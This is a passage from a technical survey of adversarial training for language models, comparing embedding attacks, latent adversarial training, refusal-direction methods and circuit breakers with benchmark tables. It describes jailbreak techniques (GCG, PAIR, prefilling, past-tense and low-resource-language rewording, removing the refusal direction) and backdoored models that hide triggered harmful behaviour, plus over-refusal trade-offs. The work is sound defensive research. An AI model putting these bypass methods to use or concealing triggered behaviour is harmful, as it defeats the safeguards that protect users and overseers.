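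Gemma's scores of 5% with CAT and 17.5% with CAPO represent two and seven behaviours out of 40, a difference that chance could easily produce. A score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The drops in GCG success from 70% or more are far too large to be chance, but these results are too imprecise to rank CAT against CAPO.

Usefulness also declined. MT-Bench scores fell for every model, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Phi-3 with CAT answered only 65% of 40 harmless requests phrased as blunt commands, compared with 90% for CAPO and 97.5% before training. R2D2 did worse than either, at 42.5%. If the paper's list of settings is right, the CAT run used six times the epsilon of the CAPO run, so the difference in loss function may not explain the gap between CAT and CAPO.

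### Why robustness to vectors might carry over to text

Changes within epsilon are too small to turn one word into another. Two embeddings of equal length that point in unrelated directions are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart, which is about 14 times the bound when epsilon is 0.1 and 28 times when it is 0.05. A GCG suffix is also outside the permitted set, because it adds tokens. The min-max formula's guarantee therefore covers almost no text except the original prompt.

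Robustness to embedding attacks might carry over to GCG because both attacks use gradients through the same layers to make a compliant opening more likely. If training makes that opening unlikely under many perturbations of a harmful prompt's embeddings, it may also block GCG suffixes that exploit similar weaknesses.

Two experiments suggest that training against embedding attacks also improves resistance to GCG. When Gemma was trained with the preference loss but without attacks, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points instead of 52.5, so most of the improvement came from the perturbations rather than the extra practice at refusing. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between Gemma models' resistance to embedding attacks and their resistance to GCG. But these were all variants of the same model, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only four.

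Robustness to embedding attacks carries over only partly to other attacks. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish two reasons why a trained model can still fail. Training may miss the most damaging change near a training prompt, or the training prompts may not cover the ways people actually ask. Embedding attacks address the first problem but do much less for a request in the past tense or in another language, which can be far from every training prompt. PAIR rewrites the whole request, so its success against Mistral fits this account.

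For prompt injection, the evidence so far is negative. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO against ten adjustable embeddings placed in or next to each planted instruction. They tried three placements, with 5 or 10 search steps. Fixed text injections then worked in 2.2% to 7.0% of test cases, compared with 1.8% for a model trained only on fixed text. But an attacker who kept refining the injections succeeded against the text-trained model in 89.1% of cases, so resistance to fixed injections is a poor measure of security. Chen and colleagues report only fixed injections for the embedding-trained models, so it is unknown how those models would do against a persistent attacker. They also used ordinary DPO, without the clean reference input.

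### What in-context learning theory adds

A theoretical analysis from 2026, which Zhang and Birrell cite, proves that this sort of carry-over can happen in a much simpler model, a single layer of linear attention (attention without the softmax step). An embedding matrix $W$ multiplies each input before it reaches that layer. The model does linear regression by in-context learning, which means it picks up the task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ in which $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, for a hidden $w$ that changes from prompt to prompt, followed by a new input whose $y$ the model must predict.

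During training, the attacker changes each embedded example by up to $\epsilon$, as in CAT. In the test, the attacker can't touch the embeddings, and instead changes the last $M$ inputs themselves by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for an adversarial suffix. The theorem limits the model's expected squared error $R$ under the test attack:

$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

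The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained matrix $W$, the factors by which it stretches different directions. The value $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of these, and $d$ is the embedding width. Because $\epsilon$, the bound on the embedding attack in training, appears only in the denominator, increasing it lowers the limit on the error under the input attack.

The theorem does not directly apply to chatbots. Its test inputs are continuous, so an attacker can shift them slightly, which is impossible with words. The proof also requires a particular starting point for the weights, an embedding no wider than the input, and a simplified training loss that is never lower than the real one. The theorem does not show how large epsilon should be either. If $W$ stays fixed while epsilon grows without limit, the model's predictions shrink to zero. The fraction in the formula vanishes, and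 the remaining error is of the same order as that of a model that always answers zero, the regression equivalent of refusing everything.

The formula does suggest a change to training. Very large singular values raise the numerator and very small ones lower the denominator, so the analysis adds a penalty for spread:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i-\bar{\sigma}\big)^2$$

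where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average singular value of the language model's embedding matrix and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Experiments on six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters gave mixed results. They measured usefulness as a win rate, the share of replies that a judge model preferred to those of an older model.

| Model | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, with penalty | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, with penalty |
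|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 36.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.8% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 67.5% | 65.8% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.7% | 29.7% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1% | 74.1% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 40.4% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

The first two models became far more useful with little change in GCG success, but Llama 3.1 lost a third of its win rate with almost no gain. It is also unclear how much of this comes from the penalty, because the runs with it used a weight of 0.1 inside the CAT loss, while the plain runs used 0.5. Varying $\gamma$ between 0.2 and 1.0 produced no consistent trend.

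### Choosing epsilon and the number of steps

Embedding lengths differ between models, so epsilon should be set as a fraction of the model's average embedding length. Most published values are between 0.05 and 0.1, and all published values are for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the compute to test a model with 70 billion parameters, so a developer working at that size or above has to search for a suitable value again.

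If epsilon is too small, the attack barely raises the probability of the harmful answer during training, and the result is similar to Gemma's training run without attacks. Benchmark scores hold up, but GCG attacks succeed about as often as before.

If epsilon is too large, text attacks fail because the model is no longer useful. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with epsilon between 0.00125 and 0.3 and various values of $\beta$. The model that best resisted GCG scored 0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25%. In the main text, they report that a larger epsilon comes with more robustness and less usefulness. They describe the opposite in an appendix, but the experiments on the singular-value penalty support the main text, because Vicuna's win rate with plain CAT fell quickly as epsilon rose towards 0.1.

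Milder damage may not show up in benchmarks, because testers usually run them without the chat template, the markup that surrounds a user's message in normal use. With the template, the trained Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions. A developer should therefore test the model on harmless requests in the same format that users' messages will have.

The number and size of the steps together limit how far an attack can move an embedding. A signed step of size $\alpha$ moves each of an embedding's $k$ coordinates by $\alpha$, so its length is $\alpha\sqrt{k}$, and $T$ steps can move the embedding by at most $T\alpha\sqrt{k}$. For Mistral, with 4,096 coordinates and 10 steps of 0.0001, this maximum is 0.064. If the bound, epsilon times the average embedding length, is larger than this maximum, it has no effect and only the steps limit the attack. Hu and colleagues deliberately set epsilon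 to infinity and control the attack through the number of steps, which leaves one fewer setting to tune.

More steps are not always better. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, going from 5 steps to 10 reduced attack success for every placement. But when the embeddings were placed between sentences, it fell only from 3.3% to 2.2%, while the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, dropped from 45.2% to 25.9%. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with a single step of length epsilon. GCG success fell by 62.5 points, at least as much as with 10 steps, though scores on knowledge and reasoning tests fell slightly more than with 10. By the rule of thumb given earlier, using one step instead of 10 reduces compute from $66N$ to $12N$ FLOPs per token, which would matter a great deal for a very large model. But they tried it on one small model and tested it only against GCG.

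The loss cut-offs affect the same balance. Loosening them to 1.0 for the toward term and −3 for the away term raised Vicuna's win rate from 23.6% to 36.7%, but lowered Llama 3.1's from 52.5% to 45.7%. Hu and colleagues saw better robustness when they removed the cut-offs and relied instead on a penalty that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. Epsilon values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the rest of the loss is the same.

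After training, the embedding attack is worth running again without any bound, and it should succeed. If it fails, the gradients have probably become misleading, and the model may look robust only because the attack's search no longer works. Xhonneux and colleagues ran this check, and the attack broke all their models. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* tested other defences and also found that unrestricted embedding attacks nearly always succeed.

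The successful attacks in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings, so a perturbation bound that looks small can still allow attacks that defeat every tested defence.

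## Latent adversarial training on hidden activations

Embedding attacks act before any layer has processed the prompt. Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same kind of attack to the residual stream between layers, using about the same compute. The argument for attacking hidden layers is based on a hypothesis about what they represent.

### Why attack the hidden layers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that a network's hidden layers represent an input in a more compressed and abstract form. If so, prompts with the same meaning but different wording should produce similar activations. To find a rare failure, a developer only has to find the activations that a triggering prompt would produce, not the prompt itself, and a gradient search can move towards those activations in small steps. Training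 against them might therefore fix a failure even if nobody has found a prompt that triggers it.

Backdoors, also called trojans, are the clearest case where perturbing activations could help. Someone who tampers with the training data can make a model misbehave whenever a secret keyword appears. The keyword is nearly impossible to guess, but changing the activations might trigger the same behaviour without it.

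The search can also reach activations that no text produces. Casper and colleagues think this is useful because a wider set of attacks may cover failures that text searches miss. But some of the training then defends against activations that never occur. To limit this, they clipped every altered activation to the range that ordinary inputs in the same batch produced. They aim to make models robust to unknown prompts, not to attackers who can edit activations.

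### Untargeted LAT

Let $f_\theta$ be the layers up to the point of attack and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. Casper and colleagues train with the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is the min-max formula from image research with $\delta$ moved to a hidden layer. The attack is untargeted, meaning it makes the correct output $y_i$ less likely without aiming for any particular bad one, so the developer needs no examples of the failure.

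To test this, the group planted trojans in several models and then trained them further on clean data. They compared LAT with attacks on the input (the embeddings, for text) and with random changes to the activations. On an image classifier, LAT gave the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and trojan removal. The results for text generation were mixed. The group gave Llama 2 7B Chat eight trojans, each making it print a nonsense string after a certain keyword, and applied LAT at layer 4 of 32. LAT removed these trojans better than embedding attacks did with one dataset of conversations, but removed them less well with another.

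In some runs, the trojan became more firmly entrenched after LAT, embedding attacks or even random changes, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. Casper and colleagues conclude that LAT is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and needs more tuning. They found no principled way to choose the perturbation size, and they did not test jailbreaks.

### One step of targeted LAT

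Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attack a target. Each of their training examples has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. One training step on Llama 2 7B Chat or Llama 3 8B goes as follows:

1. Split the network after layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and add a separate perturbation to the residual stream at each of these points. Each perturbation has its own bound, and all four apply only at the positions of the prompt's tokens.
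2. Hold the weights fixed and use projected gradient descent to adjust the four perturbations together, so as to lower the attack loss
$$-\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid f_\theta(x)+\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P_\theta(y\mid f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)$$
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and swap the two answers in the formula. The loss now falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
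4. Add a loss on harmless conversations, which the model processes without any perturbation, and update the weights.

The restriction to prompt positions matters because the same perturbation has to work with two different answers. In a chat model, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the prompt's unperturbed activations are the same whichever answer follows. A perturbation on the answer's tokens would depend on the words of the harmful answer and would make little sense if a refusal replaced them. Perturbing the prompt still affects the reply, because every token of the reply draws on the prompt.

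Attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and the group settled on four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. For harmless conversations, they trained Llama 2 on the answers in the UltraChat dataset. With Llama 3, they instead penalised changes in next-token probabilities from the original model, which generally preserved more of the model's ability. They suspect that a capable model loses some ability when it is trained to imitate answers worse than its own.

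The step uses the flattening version of the away term, $-\log(1-P)$, which Xhonneux's group could not get to work with embedding attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues got it to work, but they describe LAT as hard to tune. The dataset, the layers and the perturbation size all mattered, and the researchers had to handle numerical errors to keep training stable.

They chose the bound by trying several values, and later papers have used different ones. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used a bound of 6.0 with 16 search steps, attacking the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) used 2.0 with 8 steps, on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and placed the four attacks at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the network's depth. Both set the search's learning rate to 0.001. If the search takes signed steps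 of that size, the limit given earlier for embedding attacks is about 1.0 for 16 steps and 4,096 coordinates, so the search would never reach a bound of 6.0 on each token's vector. A developer can check this by logging how often the search reaches the bound.

### Results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with embedding attacks and compared this combination with refusal training, which uses the same toward and away losses but no attack. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three runs. The first six rows are attack success rates. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. AutoPrompt is an older token search related to GCG.

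| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU score | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |

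The model trained with latent attacks was the most robust, but its MMLU score fell from 0.638 to 0.613, while refusal training alone left the score unchanged. Refusal training accounts for much of the improvement in every row except PAIR.

Only the Llama 2 experiment isolates the contribution of the hidden-layer attack, because the Llama 3 experiment had no run with embedding attacks alone. In the Llama 2 experiment, training with embedding attacks alone cut the success rate of GCG to 1.9%, PAIR to 3.0% and prefilling to 4.3%. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness, but it could lower these rates by only a few more points. The effect on usefulness was mixed. The share of harmless requests answered rose from 94.4% to 96.2%, while the MT-Bench score fell from 0.622 to 0.586 on a scale of 0 to 1.

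Llama 3 kept more of its general ability when trained against an untargeted attack instead of a targeted one, but it was much easier to break with GCG and prefilling.

All these success rates come from an automated grader called StrongREJECT. HarmBench's grader classifies more replies as harmful. It put GCG's success rate against the original Llama 3 at 59.6%, compared with 19.7% under StrongREJECT, but the ranking of the methods stayed broadly the same. Sheshadri and colleagues also attacked the trained model by hand, and found that it would answer when they asked about the history of a weapon and then, at the end of the same question, how to make one. Independent retests have found LAT weaker than the table suggests.

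### Backdoors and the Sleeper Agents problem

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models with planted backdoors. One backdoor made the model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that such backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the harmful behaviour better.

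Adversarial training can fail to remove bad behaviour that depends on a trigger, because it penalises the behaviour only on prompts that the search finds. Those prompts may resemble the trigger without matching it. The model can then lower its loss either by losing the behaviour entirely or by producing it only on the exact trigger. Both outcomes look identical on every training prompt, but in the second, safety tests miss the behaviour unless they include the trigger.

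LAT might avoid this. If the perturbation recreates the internal state that follows a trigger, recognizing the trigger more strictly in earlier layers does not help the model, because the perturbation is applied after those layers. Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five models from a public competition. Each model had been trained with reinforcement learning to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a keyword. They trained each model using DPO, the preference method described earlier, with and without LAT, and never showed it the keyword. A reward model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. The table covers four of the five models.

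| Backdoor | Before, with keyword | DPO, with keyword | DPO and LAT, with keyword | DPO and LAT, without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor. The group also ran DPO with approximate triggers that a competition team had worked out, which resembles ordinary adversarial training. This made little difference for most backdoors, whereas adding LAT greatly improved the scores in every case. MMLU scores were usually less than one point lower with LAT than with DPO alone.

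These results are too narrow to support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that LAT is a solution to the Sleeper Agents problem. They did not test the Sleeper Agents models, and a fixed keyword is a simpler trigger than the year, which a prompt can indicate in many ways. After LAT, the keyword still lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points, so LAT had weakened the backdoors but not fully removed them.

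LAT also had the advantage of an attack that targeted the right kind of misbehaviour, harmful answers. A developer who suspects a hidden behaviour but doesn't know what it is can't choose a target this way. Untargeted LAT doesn't need a target, but in Casper's experiments it sometimes entrenched the trojan. Without the trigger, the developer also can't tell whether training has removed the behaviour or hidden it. LAT is therefore a good candidate for removing backdoors when the developer knows roughly what they do, but it is unproven for other backdoors.

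### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as facts useful for making biological weapons. For this task, Sheshadri and colleagues used perturbations that made the unwanted text more likely, and trained the model not to produce that text despite the perturbations.

The first unlearning experiment trained Llama 2 7B Chat to forget the Harry Potter books. A grader measured how much familiarity with the books the model still showed. When the prompt included a summary of the series, familiarity was 0.575 before unlearning, 0.116 after ordinary unlearning and 0.039 with LAT. For questions in Spanish, it fell from 0.683 to 0.038 after ordinary unlearning and 0.012 with LAT. MMLU scores also fell, from 0.467 to 0.456 without LAT and 0.439 with it.

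The second experiment tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and hacking from Zephyr-7B, using multiple-choice questions to measure what remained. Training directly against the hazardous text lowered the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4%. LAT lowered it further, to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The models relearned the forgotten material quickly. Sheshadri and colleagues trained them on just two examples of it, up to 20 times over, and the LAT model's biology score rose from 26.9% to 55.4%. Across all the relearning experiments, retraining closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model with LAT and 74.7% without it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it was still there. This counts against the stronger hypothesis that LAT removes the internal machinery behind a behaviour. The researchers say their results support that idea but do not confirm it.

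### ReFAT: removing the refusal direction

Searching for a perturbation takes many passes through the model. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replace the search with a short calculation. They build on a finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. To find it at layer $l$, they average the activations $h^{(l)}$ at the prompt's last token over harmful and harmless prompts, and subtract:

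$$r^{(l)}=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}h^{(l)}-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}h^{(l)}$$

Removing the direction means setting the activation's component along $r^{(l)}$ to zero, or to its average on harmless prompts. For example, if the direction is the first coordinate and its harmless average is 0.5, using the average changes the activation $(3,4)$ to $(0.5,4)$. The model then treats a harmful request much like a harmless one.

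Yu and colleagues found that jailbreaks do something similar. They compared harmful requests with versions jailbroken by GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written prompts. All four attacks shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the activations along that direction to their usual value during successful attacks, most of the attacks stopped working.

They also argue that removing the direction is close to the worst possible perturbation, but the evidence for this is weaker. They ranked it against 99 random directions for each prompt, and directions taken from the last few layers ranked near the top. However, random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are poor attacks, and they did not include a gradient search in the comparison.

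ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests, with the direction removed from its activations for some of them. Every four updates, it recalculates the direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because training changes the activations. Each training example takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass on average, compared with 11 of each for LAT or CAT. The table shows attack success rates and MMLU scores for Llama 3 8B.

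| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 63.8% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 65.2% |

The LAT row shows results for the model that Sheshadri's group released, so its training data also differed. Although the model was trained against perturbations at several layers, removing a single direction from its activations still succeeded as an attack 45% of the time. This attack requires access to the activations, but the result shows that a bounded search of activation space can miss an effective attack there.

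ReFAT did better than the other methods against PAIR but slightly worse against GCG. On Mistral 7B, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 69.7% to 21.8%, while CAT reduced it only to 45.7%. Some of the GCG strings that still worked made the model answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues think this happened because they calculated the direction from ordinary English requests, and they recommend using a more varied set.

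### LATPC: calibration after training

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) introduces LATPC, which changes ReFAT in two ways. During training, it removes the refusal direction only in the coordinates where the difference between harmful and harmless prompts varies least from pair to pair. At inference, it applies a correction for over-refusal.

The correction relies on a simple linear classifier at each layer, trained to tell ordinary requests from harmless ones that sound harmful. The classifier calculates a probability $P=\operatorname{sigmoid}(W\cdot h+b)$ that the request belongs to the second group. If $P$ is above a small threshold $P_0$, LATPC moves the activation $h$ along $W$ by

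$$\frac{\operatorname{sigmoid}^{-1}(P_0)-W\cdot h-b}{\|W\|}$$

which is the smallest move that brings the probability down to $P_0$. The request then looks ordinary to the later layers, and the model is less likely to refuse it.

The results for Llama 3 8B cover the strongest attack in the study, which puts the request into a prepared template and refines the prompt by random search. The over-refusal test has 130 harmless requests that sound harmful.

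| Training | PAIR | Template attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 11.3% | 12.9% | 44.6% |
| ReFAT | 23.9% | 88.1% | 29.2% |
| LATPC | 17.0% | 13.8% | 26.2% |

On HarmBench's requests, LATPC was about as robust as targeted LAT to the template attack, and it refused far fewer harmless requests. However, on requests from another dataset, AdvBench, the attack still worked 63% of the time against LATPC and 67% against targeted LAT.

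Yi and colleagues also tested LATPC without the correction, and over-refusal was 52.3% on Llama 3, 83.1% on Mistral 7B and 48.5% on Gemma 7B. The correction reduced these rates to 36.2%, 45.0% and 33.1%. The 36.2% for Llama 3 contradicts the 26.2% in the main results. If 36.2% is correct, LATPC refused more harmless requests than ReFAT did.

The correction also poses a safety risk. The classifiers learn only from harmless requests, some of which sound harmful, so a request that really is harmful may well trigger it too. On Mistral, turning the correction on raised the template attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. On Llama 3, the rate fell from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is surprising because the correction is designed to reduce refusals. A developer who adds such a correction should repeat the full set of attacks with it on.

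### Dropping the fixed target

Targeted LAT pushes the model toward one prepared harmful answer per request, and removing the refusal direction mostly produces plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also work through role-play, code or other languages. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for many different perturbations at once, without specifying any harmful answer.

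Their method starts from 64 random directions. It adds each direction $v_k$ at layer 10 for a batch of eight harmful prompts, and records the average change $c_k$ that this causes at layer 20. The search then adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values $\sigma_i$) of the matrix with these changes as its columns:

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}}\;\big\|[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]\big\|_*=\sum_i\sigma_i$$

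The nuclear norm grows when the changes are large and when they point in different directions. Two identical columns of length 1 have singular values of $\sqrt2$ and 0, giving a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two perpendicular columns of length 1 have singular values of 1 and 1, giving a norm of 2. Because each column is an average over eight prompts, it is long only if the direction has a similar effect on all of them.

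This formula has no term for harm. The group assumes instead that a large change to a refusing model will usually stop it refusing, and in a ten-step trial the share of harmful replies rose from 17% to about 70%. After ten search steps, the method updates the weights 20 times to train the model to refuse harmful requests under all 64 directions and answer harmless ones as before.

The table gives results for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attack scores are average StrongREJECT scores out of 100, where lower is safer. The code attack hides the request in a programming task.

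| Model | Test | No training | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| | Code attack | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| | Over-refusal | 5.6% | 21.5% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | GCG | 29.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| | Code attack | 22.3 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 8.3 |
| | Over-refusal | 10.0% | 38.4% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | GCG | 63.3 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
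| | Code attack | 25.9 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 8.9 |
| | Over-refusal | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

The most informative result is for the code attack, which the older methods hardly reduced even though they worked well against GCG. This fits the claim that those methods train on too narrow a range of behaviour. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 most varied of 512 directions protected the model as well as all 512 did, so variety mattered more than number. The over-refusal figures are less certain, because training included 1,000 other prompts from the same benchmark.

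Chen, Wang and colleagues count 64 directions run in parallel as a single pass, which gives 0.31 passes per direction, compared with 20 per perturbation in targeted LAT. Each direction still has to go through the network with each of the eight prompts, so FLOPs don't fall 64-fold, and the search takes about 64 times as much memory for activations. The group also needed different perturbation strengths for different models, using 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for the other two. They add that their perturbations, like those of other LAT methods, explore only straight-line changes near the original activations, while real jailbreaks may follow more complicated paths.

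Other work changes the training data instead of the attack. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies targeted LAT to statements from a personality questionnaire, using perturbations that push the model to agree with undesirable statements. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports robustness comparable to ordinary LAT with a thousandth as many training examples and no harmful requests.

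### Circuit breakers: no attack search

Circuit breakers also work on hidden activations, but they don't use adversarial training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reason in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that the model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, however the jailbreak is worded. If training disrupts those states, the developer doesn't have to find the attacks that lead to them.

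The method compares the activations $h$ of the model in training with the activations $h_0$ of a frozen copy of the original. At step $t$ of $T$, the loss for a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless one $x_r$ is

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big)+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\big\|h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\big\|$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The first term reroutes harmful activations. The cosine is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and 0 once the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones, at which point the term stops pushing. The second term keeps harmless activations where they were. Its weight rises from zero during training until the two are equal.

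The harmful texts have to put the model into the states that training is meant to disrupt. A model that already refuses well may not enter those states if it sees the harmful request first, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests and kept only the harmful answers. For Llama 3, they also added refusal examples to the harmless set to preserve the model's existing behaviour.

Averaged over ten tests, the attack success rate on Mistral 7B fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. On Llama 3 8B it fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. MT-Bench scores barely changed, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama. Each example needs one extra forward pass, through the frozen copy. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training therefore takes about $8N$ FLOPs per token, compared with $66N$ for training with a ten-step embedding attack.

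The loss doesn't specify what the model should write once its harmful states are gone. Yi and colleagues left circuit breakers out of their attack comparison because the models often responded to jailbreaks with repetitive or meaningless text. Such responses prevent harm, but a developer who wants a clear refusal would need to train the model further.

The robustness figures also depend on the strength of the attack. Zou and colleagues reported that attacks on the input embeddings succeeded against the protected Llama 3 only 9.6% of the time. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate to 100% with a few simple changes to the attack. Schwinn notes that this may not carry over to realistic attacks, since users can't send embeddings. But an embedding attack with no bound should nearly always succeed, so the original 9.6% was a sign that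 the attack was too weak.

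## Widening the range of attacks used in training

Training on continuous attacks teaches a model to refuse the requests in its training set even when attacked, but people can put the same requests in words that resemble nothing in that set. Hu and colleagues used a second language model to write fluent prompts, and tested them on a version of Llama 3 8B trained with CAT, the embedding method described earlier. For 88 of 100 harmful behaviours, at least one of these prompts worked, while GCG worked for only four. Against a version trained with LAT, the fluent prompts worked for 94 behaviours and GCG for nine.

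Even a change of tense can get past a model's adversarial training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests in the past tense, with 20 attempts at each. R2D2, which had been trained on GCG strings, complied with 23% of the original requests and 98% of the past-tense ones, though the second figure was 56% and 79% under two other automatic judges. The future tense worked almost as well on R2D2, at 94%, but was less effective than the past tense against every other model they tested.

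Translation can have a similar effect. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites a 79% success rate against GPT-4 for harmful requests in languages with little training data, compared with under 15% for widely used languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) covers ten languages and also finds models generally less robust in the rarer ones. These were ordinary commercial and open models, so the results don't show how much adversarial training would help.

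### Weak attacks or narrow coverage

Such failures can mean that the attacks used in training were too weak or that the training prompts covered too little of what people write. Hu and colleagues argue that research has focused on attack strength and neglected coverage.

The theory of embedding attacks discussed earlier, from Fu and Wang's *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), concerns the strength of the attacks used in training. Larger perturbations in training lower the theory's upper bound on the error under attack. But the test prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, apart from the attacker's changes, so the theorem doesn't cover requests made in new ways.

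The experiments suggest that simple rewordings succeed because training did not cover them. The CAT model that failed on 88 behaviours had trained with unbounded embedding attacks and 20 search steps instead of the usual 10. Stronger attacks around the same prompts had not prevented those failures.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion closed the past-tense gap without searching for attacks. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations and refusals of 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on 50 other requests. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

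| Past-tense refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred training examples were enough to stop attacks that rephrase harmful requests in the past tense, but cutting the attacks' success rate from 24% to zero raised over-refusal from 6% to 22%. The fix also required knowing about the past-tense attack in advance, and nobody can list every possible wording.

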